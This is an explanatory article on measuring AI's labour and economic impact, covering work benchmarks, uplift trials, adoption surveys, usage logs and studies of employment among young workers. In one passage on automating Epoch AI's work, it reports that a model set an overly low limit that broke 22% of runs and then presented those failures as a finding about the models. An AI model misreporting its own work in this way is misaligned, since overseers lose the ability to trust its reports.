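The Remote Labor Index gives a much lower estimate of how much paid work AI can do. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, built it with Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's 240 projects, most of which the researchers bought from freelancers who had already done the work. The projects include animation, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. People took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours to complete them, and some projects cost more than $10,000.

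An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and must deliver the whole project. Trained evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but almost every project failed, so high agreement would be expected even by chance. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

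The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports July 2026 scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5 is roughly 11% to 20%, so the improvement is well beyond what chance would explain.

Some of the improvement came from better equipment, though. The newer models had a full desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it improved or the budget ran out. Fable 5's budget was $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others. These are sensible conditions for testing what a model can do, but the scores don't show how the 2025 models would have done with the same help.

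### Why GPT-5.5 scored 85% on one and 6% on the other

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that experts wrote from their own jobs | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Instructions | Detailed, with full context | The client's brief and files |
| Graders | Experts who aren't told which work is AI's | Evaluators who use the human work as a reference |
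| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The kind of work is probably the main reason for the difference. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval concentrates on tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. Language models are good at those. Freelancers on the Remote Labor Index more often had to produce a 3D model, a video or a building plan, which requires skill with visual software. One project was to design a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models' attempts, but its crude prongs still looked unprofessional.

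Task length doesn't consistently predict how well models do. GDPval scores fell as tasks got longer, but on the Remote Labor Index models did no worse on projects that took people longer. A model can finish digital art or programming work in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to calculate time horizons from its Remote Labor Index results.

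GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out work that depends on talking to other people, which probably raises AI's scores. The Remote Labor Index also excludes back-end programming because its evaluators couldn't easily assess it on their web platform, and this probably lowers AI's score. Neither score estimates the share of all jobs that AI could do. GDPval is better evidence of whether AI can give a professional a useful draft, while the Remote Labor Index is better evidence of whether a client could use AI instead of hiring the professional.

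They also show why this kind of testing is hard to automate. Human graders needed over an hour for each GDPval comparison. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other (71%). The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge and adjusted it to match the human verdicts on older models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around the model, which current agents do unreliably.

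### How an uplift trial works

Neither benchmark has a person working with the AI. Uplift is the difference in people's results with and without AI help, and the best way to measure it is a randomised trial. The researchers randomly decide who may use AI, give both groups the same work and compare the average results:

$$\text{uplift} = \bar{y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{y}_{\text{control}}$$

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't would be misleading, since the users may be more skilled or have easier work. Random assignment removes such differences on average, though small groups can still differ by luck. Researchers also have to count each person's results in the group they were originally assigned to. If participants who find AI frustrating quit and the researchers leave them out, AI will look more helpful than it was.

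A trial's result depends on what the control group is allowed to use. People without a chatbot still have search engines, videos and their own knowledge, so the trial can find zero uplift even if the chatbot gives good advice.

### The public and medical decisions

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, ran a trial with colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere in which 1,298 people in Britain dealt with imaginary medical problems. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios. Participants had to suggest what the condition might be and choose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would.

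| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did at least as well as the chatbot users on both measures. Some participants left out important symptoms, and others got the right suggestion from the chatbot but didn't include it in their answer. Neither medical exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

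The trial is strong evidence that a chatbot's medical knowledge didn't reach ordinary users, at least with these models. It provides little evidence about doctors, who know which details to mention. Participants were also acting out an illness from a written description. Someone with real chest pain can answer follow-up questions about it, but may be too frightened to read the chatbot's reply carefully.

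### Experienced programmers

The finding mentioned earlier, that AI slowed programmers down by 19%, comes from METR's trial *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from projects they were already working on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Each developer therefore worked both with and without AI, which reduces the effect of differences in skill.

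The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from about 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had reduced their time by 20%.

The trial supports a narrow conclusion about speed. These developers knew their large, mature projects very well, so they had less to gain from a tool that explained or searched the code. Sixteen people are also too few to represent programmers in general.

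METR started a larger trial later in 2025 and published its first results in February 2026. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR reports changes in completion time, so the returning group's estimate went from +19% in the earlier trial to −18%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes that estimate as essentially unchanged, which seems to be a misreading.

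Neither new estimate is reliable, and METR itself called the results very weak evidence. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. The missing people and tasks were probably those AI helped most, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. This problem will get worse for everyone who runs such trials, because fewer people will be willing to work without AI as it becomes more useful.

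### Novices in a biology laboratory

Models do very well on written tests of biology laboratory knowledge, so they might help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, using harmless tasks in place of the dangerous work.

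The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants got access to a laboratory, a list of goals and safety training, but no instructions on how to do the experiments. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual biological safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The people who judged success didn't know which group each participant was in.

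The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial found no evidence of a benefit on this measure, but with nine successes in total it couldn't rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate.

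The results for AI look better on the smaller steps. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 recorded stages. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI raised success on a typical one by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

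The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a written description. Unlike the developers in METR's study, these users became less impressed with AI as the trial went on.

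Much of the difficulty in the laboratory trial was physical. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still a very large increase. A safety assessment based only on the computer tasks would overstate how much AI helped in the laboratory, but the laboratory trial alone would not show how much it helped with planning and analysis.

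### Trials of older models

Trials take months to run and publish, and by then the models they tested are old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and the biology trial ended the month OpenAI released GPT-5. The best model now scores 23 points higher than GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This delay usually weakens a negative result more than a positive one. If a 2025 model helped novices grow cells, a stronger model with the same access would probably help at least as much. But a 2025 model's failure to help them produce a virus is weak evidence about a model from late 2026, especially since some of the failures came from wrong DNA sequences, which a better model might get right. The biology trial therefore doesn't prove that today's models are safe.

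The causes of failure may persist after the figures are out of date. Patients will still leave out symptoms, and people will still misjudge how much time they have saved. A newer chatbot might ask about the missing symptoms, but researchers would need another trial to find out whether patients answer and then follow the advice.

### Does capability or organisation set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit the speed of AI's effects more than the models' abilities will. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and consider AI a transformative technology. Even if AI designs new drugs much faster, for example, patients will still have to wait for clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers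 to study how to speed up such steps safely.

They contrast this with technological determinism, their term for the view that superintelligent AI would simply remove such obstacles. They attribute this view to many heads of AI companies, who predict a century of progress within a few years, and to some of the industry's strongest critics.

Data from software companies provide some evidence for the organisational view. *Vibe Coding* cites figures from the analytics firm Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The companies wrote code faster, but work piled up at the next step. Since this wasn't a randomised trial, other changes in the companies may partly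 explain the results.

But more capable agents could also do the next step. An agent that finds the missing files itself doesn't need a detailed request, and one that reliably tests its own code leaves less for a reviewer to do. Progress might then look slow for years and suddenly speed up, because a task still needs a person until an agent can do it well enough alone.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular work from Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards expected of an employee, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised their work on every task. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models. But Fable 5.1 could make a basic chart acceptably in one try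 most of the time, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it, without having needed to reorganise.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "a new standard for professional work", but Hong found that GPT-6.2 Astra also fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Even if a later model meets that standard, employers will have to decide how much checking they can skip. In the GDPval calculation, an expert with a perfect model was only 3.6 times as fast because checking each result took 109 minutes. Better models can make it reasonable to check less, but an employer first needs evidence that they are reliable on its own work, and hospitals and banks may also need a regulator's permission. The checking needed also depends on the task, since a glance is enough for a basic chart but someone still has to open the 3D file for a building plan.

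## Measuring who uses AI and for what

The adoption rate is the share of people or organisations that use AI, under a stated definition of use. Researchers measure it mainly with surveys and with usage logs, the records that AI companies keep of what people type into their products. A good survey can represent a whole country, including people who never use AI and people who use several companies' products, but it depends on respondents knowing and remembering what they did. Logs record what people did, hour by hour, but each company has logs only for its own users, and the logs rarely show what happened after the conversation ended.

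### Five adoption rates

Stanford HAI's 2026 report put AI adoption at 88% of organisations and generative AI adoption at 53% of the population. The first figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey, described in its *AI at work but not at scale*. Official business surveys give much lower rates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports 17% to 20% for American businesses, and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found 20% in Europe, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Surveys of individuals give rates in between, such as the figure of about 41% from the Real-Time Population Survey cited in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

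| Rate | Who counts | What counts as use | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Organisations whose staff answered McKinsey's survey | Regular use of AI in at least one business function | June–July 2025 |
| 53% | "Population", with no country named | Generative AI | Within three years of its mass-market launch |
| 17–20% | US businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | December 2025–May 2026 |
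| 20% | EU businesses with at least 10 employees | Any of eight AI technologies, for any business purpose | 2025 |
| 41% | Individuals in the US | Generative AI for work | November 2025 |

The 53% figure is the hardest to interpret. If it referred to the whole world, it would mean over 4 billion people, but OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at just over 1 billion. In Stanford HAI's country ranking, the United States came 24th with 28.3%, so very few countries could be above 53% on that measure. The 53% and 28.3% appear side by side in the report's highlights, but they must use different populations or different definitions of use.

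The 88% figure covers the employers of 1,993 people who answered McKinsey's survey, and these weren't typical businesses. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the next round, when the rate was 89%, more than a third of the respondents whose company size is known worked for organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. The survey is therefore decent evidence about big companies but weak evidence about small businesses such as restaurants and plumbing firms.

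McKinsey has also changed its definition of AI use several times. In 2017, an organisation counted as a user if it used AI in a core part of its business or at scale. From 2020, it counted if it had adopted AI in at least one function, and since 2025 it has counted if it regularly uses AI in at least one. The reported rate rose from 78% in the last survey before the 2025 change to 88% in the first one after it, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the new definition.

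### When the Census Bureau changed its question

Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, an American think tank. In November, the bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions" instead, and the share rose to 17.3%.

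Almost all of the jump must have come from the new wording. Allen found that the rate under the old wording had grown by 68% in a year. At that pace, it would have risen from 10% to about 10.9% in two more months, so the new wording would account for the remaining increase of more than six percentage points.

The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) uses European data to show what the old question missed. Only about 21% of EU firms that use AI use it for production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales and 31% for organising business processes. A furniture maker that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no in September and yes in November.

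The European pattern didn't fit the United States well, though. In Europe, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it for production. On that basis, the St. Louis Fed's economists estimated that about 34% of American firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025. The 10% of firms that reported using AI under the old question in October would imply about 45%, but only 17% reported using it under the new question.

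The rest of the difference may come from how the two surveys describe AI. Eurostat's questionnaire lists eight technologies, such as speech recognition and image recognition, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. People disagree about what counts as AI, so a manager might not think of an automatic phone system until it appears on a list. The Census Bureau found higher rates when it asked more detailed questions in special supplements. American firms would therefore probably report a higher rate than European firms if they answered Eurostat's questions, even though the published rates are similar, at 17% to 20% for America and 20% for Europe.

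The measured adoption rate also depends on the time period the question covers. Suppose 10% of firms use AI every week and another 20% use it once every four weeks. A question about the past two weeks would count all of the first group and half of the second, for an adoption rate of 20%. A question about the past year would count both groups, for a rate of 30%.

Firms seem to have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed describes a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared what businesses expected with what they reported six months later. In 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

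### Counting firms or counting workers

A survey of businesses usually gives a corner shop the same weight as a supermarket chain. This makes sense for counting the businesses that use AI, but not for counting the people who work for them. If a country has 900 small firms and 100 large ones, and the large ones employ 70% of all workers, equal weighting gives the large firms only 10% of the weight.

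| | Firms | Share using AI | Firms using AI | Share of all workers | Workers at AI-using firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 900 | 10% | 90 | 30% | 3% |
| Large | 100 | 60% | 60 | 70% | 42% |
| Total | 1,000 | 15% | 150 | 100% | 45% |

The adoption rate is 15% of firms or 45% of employment, from the same answers. (The second figure assumes that firms using AI are about as big as others in their group.)

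The real difference is smaller but still large. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment.

This helps explain why 35% to 40% of American workers said they used AI on the job when only 5% to 7% of firms did, a difference that had puzzled economists. The St. Louis Fed's economists concluded that the disconnect was "mostly illusory" and blamed the narrow question. They seem to be right that it was mostly a matter of measurement, but weighting matters more than wording. The new wording accounts for about 8 of the 31 points between the last result from the old question and the 41% figure for individuals, and weighting accounts for another 14.

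The remaining 9-point gap may be real. If 41% of workers use AI for work but only 32% work at firms that report using it, some of those users must work at firms that answered no. Differences between the samples could explain this, but so could employees who use a chatbot without telling anyone. The person who answers the survey for a company may not know that the sales team uses one to write emails.

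### From conversations to percentages

Usage logs record what people do with AI directly, so researchers don't have to ask one person what everybody else is doing. The two best-known studies of these logs are the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of Claude, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which covers the period from ChatGPT's launch to July 2025. Both turn conversations into percentages in much the same way.

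The company first draws a sample. For its March 2026 edition, Anthropic took 1 million conversations from about a week in February. It now samples every day, which is better because use varies over time, as its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) shows. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the American tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A sample from that week alone would have greatly overestimated the demand for tax advice.

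A language model then labels the sample, so that researchers don't have to read people's private messages. Anthropic has Claude answer set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether the user wanted help with work, coursework or something personal. Chatterji and colleagues used GPT-5. David Deming, who co-wrote the study, explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, on the blog forklightning, that some people keep a single conversation going and jump between topics. So the team labelled individual messages and gave the model the previous ten for context.

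The measured share of each use can depend heavily on whether messages or conversations are counted. Suppose someone has nine conversations about cooking, with two messages each, and one about programming, with 20 messages. Programming makes up 10% of the conversations but 53% of the messages.

The next step is to match the labels to a list of tasks. Both companies use O*NET, a database supported by the US Department of Labor that describes what people do in each occupation. OpenAI's researchers sorted messages into 332 work activities and then into 41 broader groups. Anthropic matches conversations to tasks and then to the occupations that usually perform them. (Economists also use these matches to study exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform or speed up.)

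Matching a session to an occupation doesn't identify the user's job. Managers made up 23% of the people who answered Anthropic's user survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of the sessions. Presumably managers mostly ask Claude for help with tasks other than management.

Finally, the company adds up the labels and publishes each one's share, leaving out very small groups to protect people's privacy. A category's share can fall even as its use grows. In the year to mid-2025, work-related ChatGPT messages grew 3.4-fold, but other messages grew eightfold, so work's share fell from about half to 27%.

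### Where the Claude and ChatGPT data disagree

People use both products mainly for writing, explanations and advice. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages. In Anthropic's June data, the most common results of a conversation were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Other results differ a great deal:

| | ChatGPT, mid-2025 | Claude's chat product, February 2026 |
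|---|---|---|
| What the researchers counted | Messages | Conversations |
| Use outside work | 73% | 54% (42% personal, 12% coursework) |
| Programming | 4.2% | 35% (all computer and mathematical tasks) |

The most likely explanation for the eightfold gap is that programmers prefer Claude. If one person writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT for recipes, each company's data covers only part of that person's AI use. The programming categories aren't identical, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Counting messages probably doesn't explain it either, because programming conversations tend to be long, which would raise ChatGPT's figure.

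The studies also seem to conflict on how use changes as people gain experience. ChatGPT users sent relatively more personal messages the longer they stayed. With Claude, people who had signed up a year earlier used it for personal matters in 38% of conversations, compared with 44% for the newest users. But OpenAI's study followed groups of users over time, while Anthropic's compared old and new users at a single moment. Claude's early users may have been more interested in work from the start, and those who found it useless had already left.

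### What the logs miss

Neither company's data fully covers business use, which matters most for the economy. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) now updates the ChatGPT figures regularly, but it leaves out enterprise accounts and the coding product Codex. OpenAI acknowledges that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. Anthropic includes businesses that connect their own software to Claude, but only if the traffic goes directly through Anthropic. Automated traffic is also hard to count, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many small requests, and the classifier labels each one as a separate task. Redesigning Claude Code could therefore change the figures even if programmers kept doing the same work.

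The labels contain errors too. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* criticises OpenAI's researchers for checking their classifiers against only 149 conversations. People who labelled those conversations agreed only moderately on the topics (0.46 out of 1, after allowing for chance) and hardly at all on how well the conversations had gone (0.13).

Classification errors matter most for rare uses. Suppose 2% of messages are about relationships, and a classifier finds 90% of those but also wrongly adds 3% of all other messages. The published share would be 4.7%, more than double the true share. The ChatGPT study put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9%, and a check of 149 conversations with the same mix would contain only about three examples.

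Still, the study is good evidence against a *Harvard Business Review* article that named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. Even if the study undercounted conversations about relationships by a factor of five, relationships wouldn't be the most common topic on ChatGPT. The article relied on posts in online forums, where people are more likely to describe an emotional conversation with a chatbot than a request to fix their grammar.

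The most serious gap is that logs don't show outcomes. A log can show that Claude wrote a report, but not whether anyone read it. Anthropic publishes a success rate, which is about 5 percentage points higher for experienced users than for newer ones, or 3 to 4 points higher after adjusting for the task and other factors. But Claude itself judges whether each conversation succeeded, and it can't check whether the advice worked.

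Anthropic has started to fill this gap by linking usage to a survey of about 9,700 users, 86% of whom said AI had made them faster. Only people who still used Claude often enough qualified for the survey, so it mostly leaves out people who were disappointed with it. About 30% of respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% are women. Respondents may also misjudge how much time they save, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

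### How often, how much and who does the work

A yes-or-no adoption rate can saturate, as a benchmark can, and then miss most of the change in how organisations use AI. McKinsey's rate rose only from 88% to 89% between 2025 and 2026. Over the same year, the share of respondents whose organisations used AI in at least three functions rose from 51% to 56%, and the share of large organisations making wider use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%.

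The adoption rate can also be higher at an organisation that uses AI less. Suppose 40 of the 100 employees at one company use AI for five minutes a week, while 20 of the 100 at another use it for an hour a day. The first company has twice the adoption rate, but the second uses AI for 30 times as many hours over a five-day week. Time isn't a perfect measure of intensity either, since an agent can work for hours after a single instruction.

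It therefore helps to know how much of the work people hand over. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user gives Claude a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the two work on it together or the user is learning or checking something. The median chat conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Both count as one use of AI for writing, but the Claude Code user did much less of the work. Anthropic also rates Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat. About two thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks.

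OpenAI divides messages differently, into asking for information, doing a task and expressing feelings or views. Asking made up 52% of messages in July 2025, and doing had declined over the previous year. Anthropic, however, had reported that people were increasingly handing over whole tasks. Deming points out that Anthropic looked only at conversations it could match to job tasks, while the ChatGPT study covered everything. The companies' categories also differ. Someone who spends an hour improving a report with a chatbot is "doing" in OpenAI's scheme, but would usually count as augmentation in Anthropic's.

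Business surveys can also measure how firms use AI. The Census Bureau's 2026 supplement, which Bonney and colleagues analysed, covered the business functions in which firms used AI and the tasks that workers used it for. Such questions distinguish a firm that uses AI only for its advertisements from one that uses it in every department, although both count the same towards the 18%.

### Where the data are thinnest

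The official business surveys described here cover only the United States and Europe. Elsewhere, researchers depend much more on company logs, which have the least information about places with few users. OpenAI's country rankings for the second quarter of 2026 cover 144 countries, but only 126 had enough data to estimate how much people used ChatGPT for images and other media. The rankings leave out countries where OpenAI doesn't operate, no matter how much people there use AI.

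Even with enough data, usage logs can give a misleading picture of a poor country, because the few early users may include many programmers and hardly any farmers. Anthropic found that usage in some lower-income countries was surprisingly complex, apparently because technical users still made up much of the user base there.

It is also unclear whether poorer countries are catching up. Chatterji and colleagues found faster growth in lower-income countries, but adoption grows faster in a country that goes from 1% to 3% than in one that goes from 30% to 45%, even though the gap between them widens from 29 to 42 percentage points. OpenAI said in its August report that the gap was closing, but its main chart showed changes in countries' ranks, which can improve without the gap shrinking. Two of the three biggest climbers, Uruguay and Costa Rica, are also much richer than the world's poorest countries.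 Anthropic's data suggest that the gap is widening, because the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of Claude use in February 2026, after adjusting for population, up from 45% three months earlier.

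## Measuring effects on jobs and productivity

A company that starts using AI may hire fewer people afterwards, but it might have done so anyway. Employment also depends on interest rates, consumer demand and much else, so to isolate AI's effect, economists have to estimate what would have happened without it. They usually begin by identifying which jobs AI could affect most.

### Exposure scores

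*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) provides probably the best-known exposure scores for occupations. Both people and GPT-4 rated 19,265 tasks from O*NET. A task counted as directly exposed if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. Other tasks could be sped up that much only with extra software built around the model, and the rest counted as unexposed.

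Suppose a job has 20 tasks. A model alone would speed up 4 of them, and a model with extra software would speed up 8 more. The job's score depends on how much those 8 count.

| Weight on tasks that need extra software | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 20 | 0.2 |
| Half | (4 + 0.5 × 8) / 20 | 0.4 |
| Full | (4 + 8) / 20 | 0.6 |

The choice of weight greatly affects the headline figure. The share of American workers with at least half their tasks exposed was about 3% with no weight, 19% with half weight and 49% with full weight. Most later studies cite the half-weight version, but it is harder to defend now that much of the software raters had to imagine in 2023 exists.

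The ratings are also noisy. People and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a model alone would speed up a task, but they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance, because each rated only about 15% of tasks as exposed. They agreed more closely on scores for whole occupations, where some of the errors cancel out. Even so, barbers were scored as fairly exposed, because a task's importance to the job has little effect on the score.

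Even a perfect exposure score wouldn't predict whether a job will grow or shrink. Suppose an accounting firm prepares 100 tax returns at 10 hours each, and AI cuts the time to 8 hours. If the number of returns stays the same, the firm needs 800 hours of work instead of 1,000 and may cut staff. If lower prices bring in 40 more returns, it needs 1,120 hours and has to hire. The accountants' exposure is the same in both cases. Eloundou and colleagues say their measure doesn't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them.

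A job can also be highly exposed to AI even when hardly anyone in it uses AI. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) finds that people use AI for a fraction of what it could feasibly do.

### Comparing more and less exposed workers

To look for an effect on jobs, economists often compare more and less exposed occupations before and after AI spread:

$$\text{estimated effect} = \text{change in exposed jobs} - \text{change in less exposed jobs}$$

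This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. That is a big assumption for the period around ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The Federal Reserve had started raising interest rates that March, and technology companies were about to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Remote work had also made it harder to train beginners. All three could have hurt office workers, who tend to have high exposure scores.

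The most prominent study of this kind, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. It first appeared in August 2025, and the latest version includes data up to June 2026. The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that used ADP throughout the period.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment after November 2022 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employment across the whole sample rose by 6%.

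By the study's current method, the shortfall has grown by 4 percentage points in about a year, from 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions reported declines of 13% and then 16%, but those figures aren't directly comparable with the current one because their calculation adjusted for shocks to individual firms.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then tried to rule out other explanations. Removing technology firms or computer occupations made little difference, which counts against over-hiring in that industry as the main cause. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for several other differences between them:

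| Adjustment | Employment gap, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

The result for interest rates is reassuring but not conclusive, because the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant. Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. AI may also be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data can't show how much each explanation contributes.

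Timing is another difficulty. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned them to their 2018–2019 level around the time ChatGPT came out in late 2022. A simple return to normal would have stopped there, but they fell about another 17 points.

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in occupations exposed to AI began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, accepts that AI probably didn't cause the earliest declines in exposed jobs. With the fullest set of adjustments, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024.

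Two findings make AI a more plausible cause of the later decline. Jobs for young workers fell mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while the pattern was flat or unclear where people use it as a collaborator. It is hard to see why interest rates would follow that distinction. Firms also reduced their hiring of young workers instead of dismissing more of them, as you would expect if AI were taking over beginners' tasks while managers kept the staff they had. (A general hiring slowdown would look much the same, though, since young people depend most on new openings.)

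The size of the effect may not apply to the whole country. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −5.5 to +1.1, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources nearly matched in professional, information and financial services. They differed sharply in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster in the survey. The government changed the survey's population weights in 2024, which explains part of the difference. ADP's clients are also larger than average, and some of the missing jobs may have moved to small firms outside the ADP sample.

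### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

If AI is reducing the number of entry-level jobs, the reduction should presumably be largest at firms that use it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) tested this in Denmark. It surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and teachers, and linked their answers to official records of pay, hours and employment.

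Workers who used chatbots had almost the same changes in earnings and hours as those who didn't. Two years after ChatGPT's release, the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. Employment of young people in exposed occupations declined in Denmark, as in the American data, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early decline, because it is based on actual adoption rather than a guess about which jobs are exposed. Many users did take on new tasks, such as checking AI's output or, for teachers, detecting homework written by AI. About 85% of users put at least some of the time they saved into other work.

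The Danish study has two weaknesses as a guide to late 2026. Its records end in December 2024, when most people were using chatbots and few had agents that could finish a job unattended. Comparing adopters with non-adopters can also miss effects on both groups. If an advertising agency uses AI to win customers from a rival that doesn't, the rival may stop hiring. Firms may also delay hiring because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it yet.

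### Why the national figures look calm

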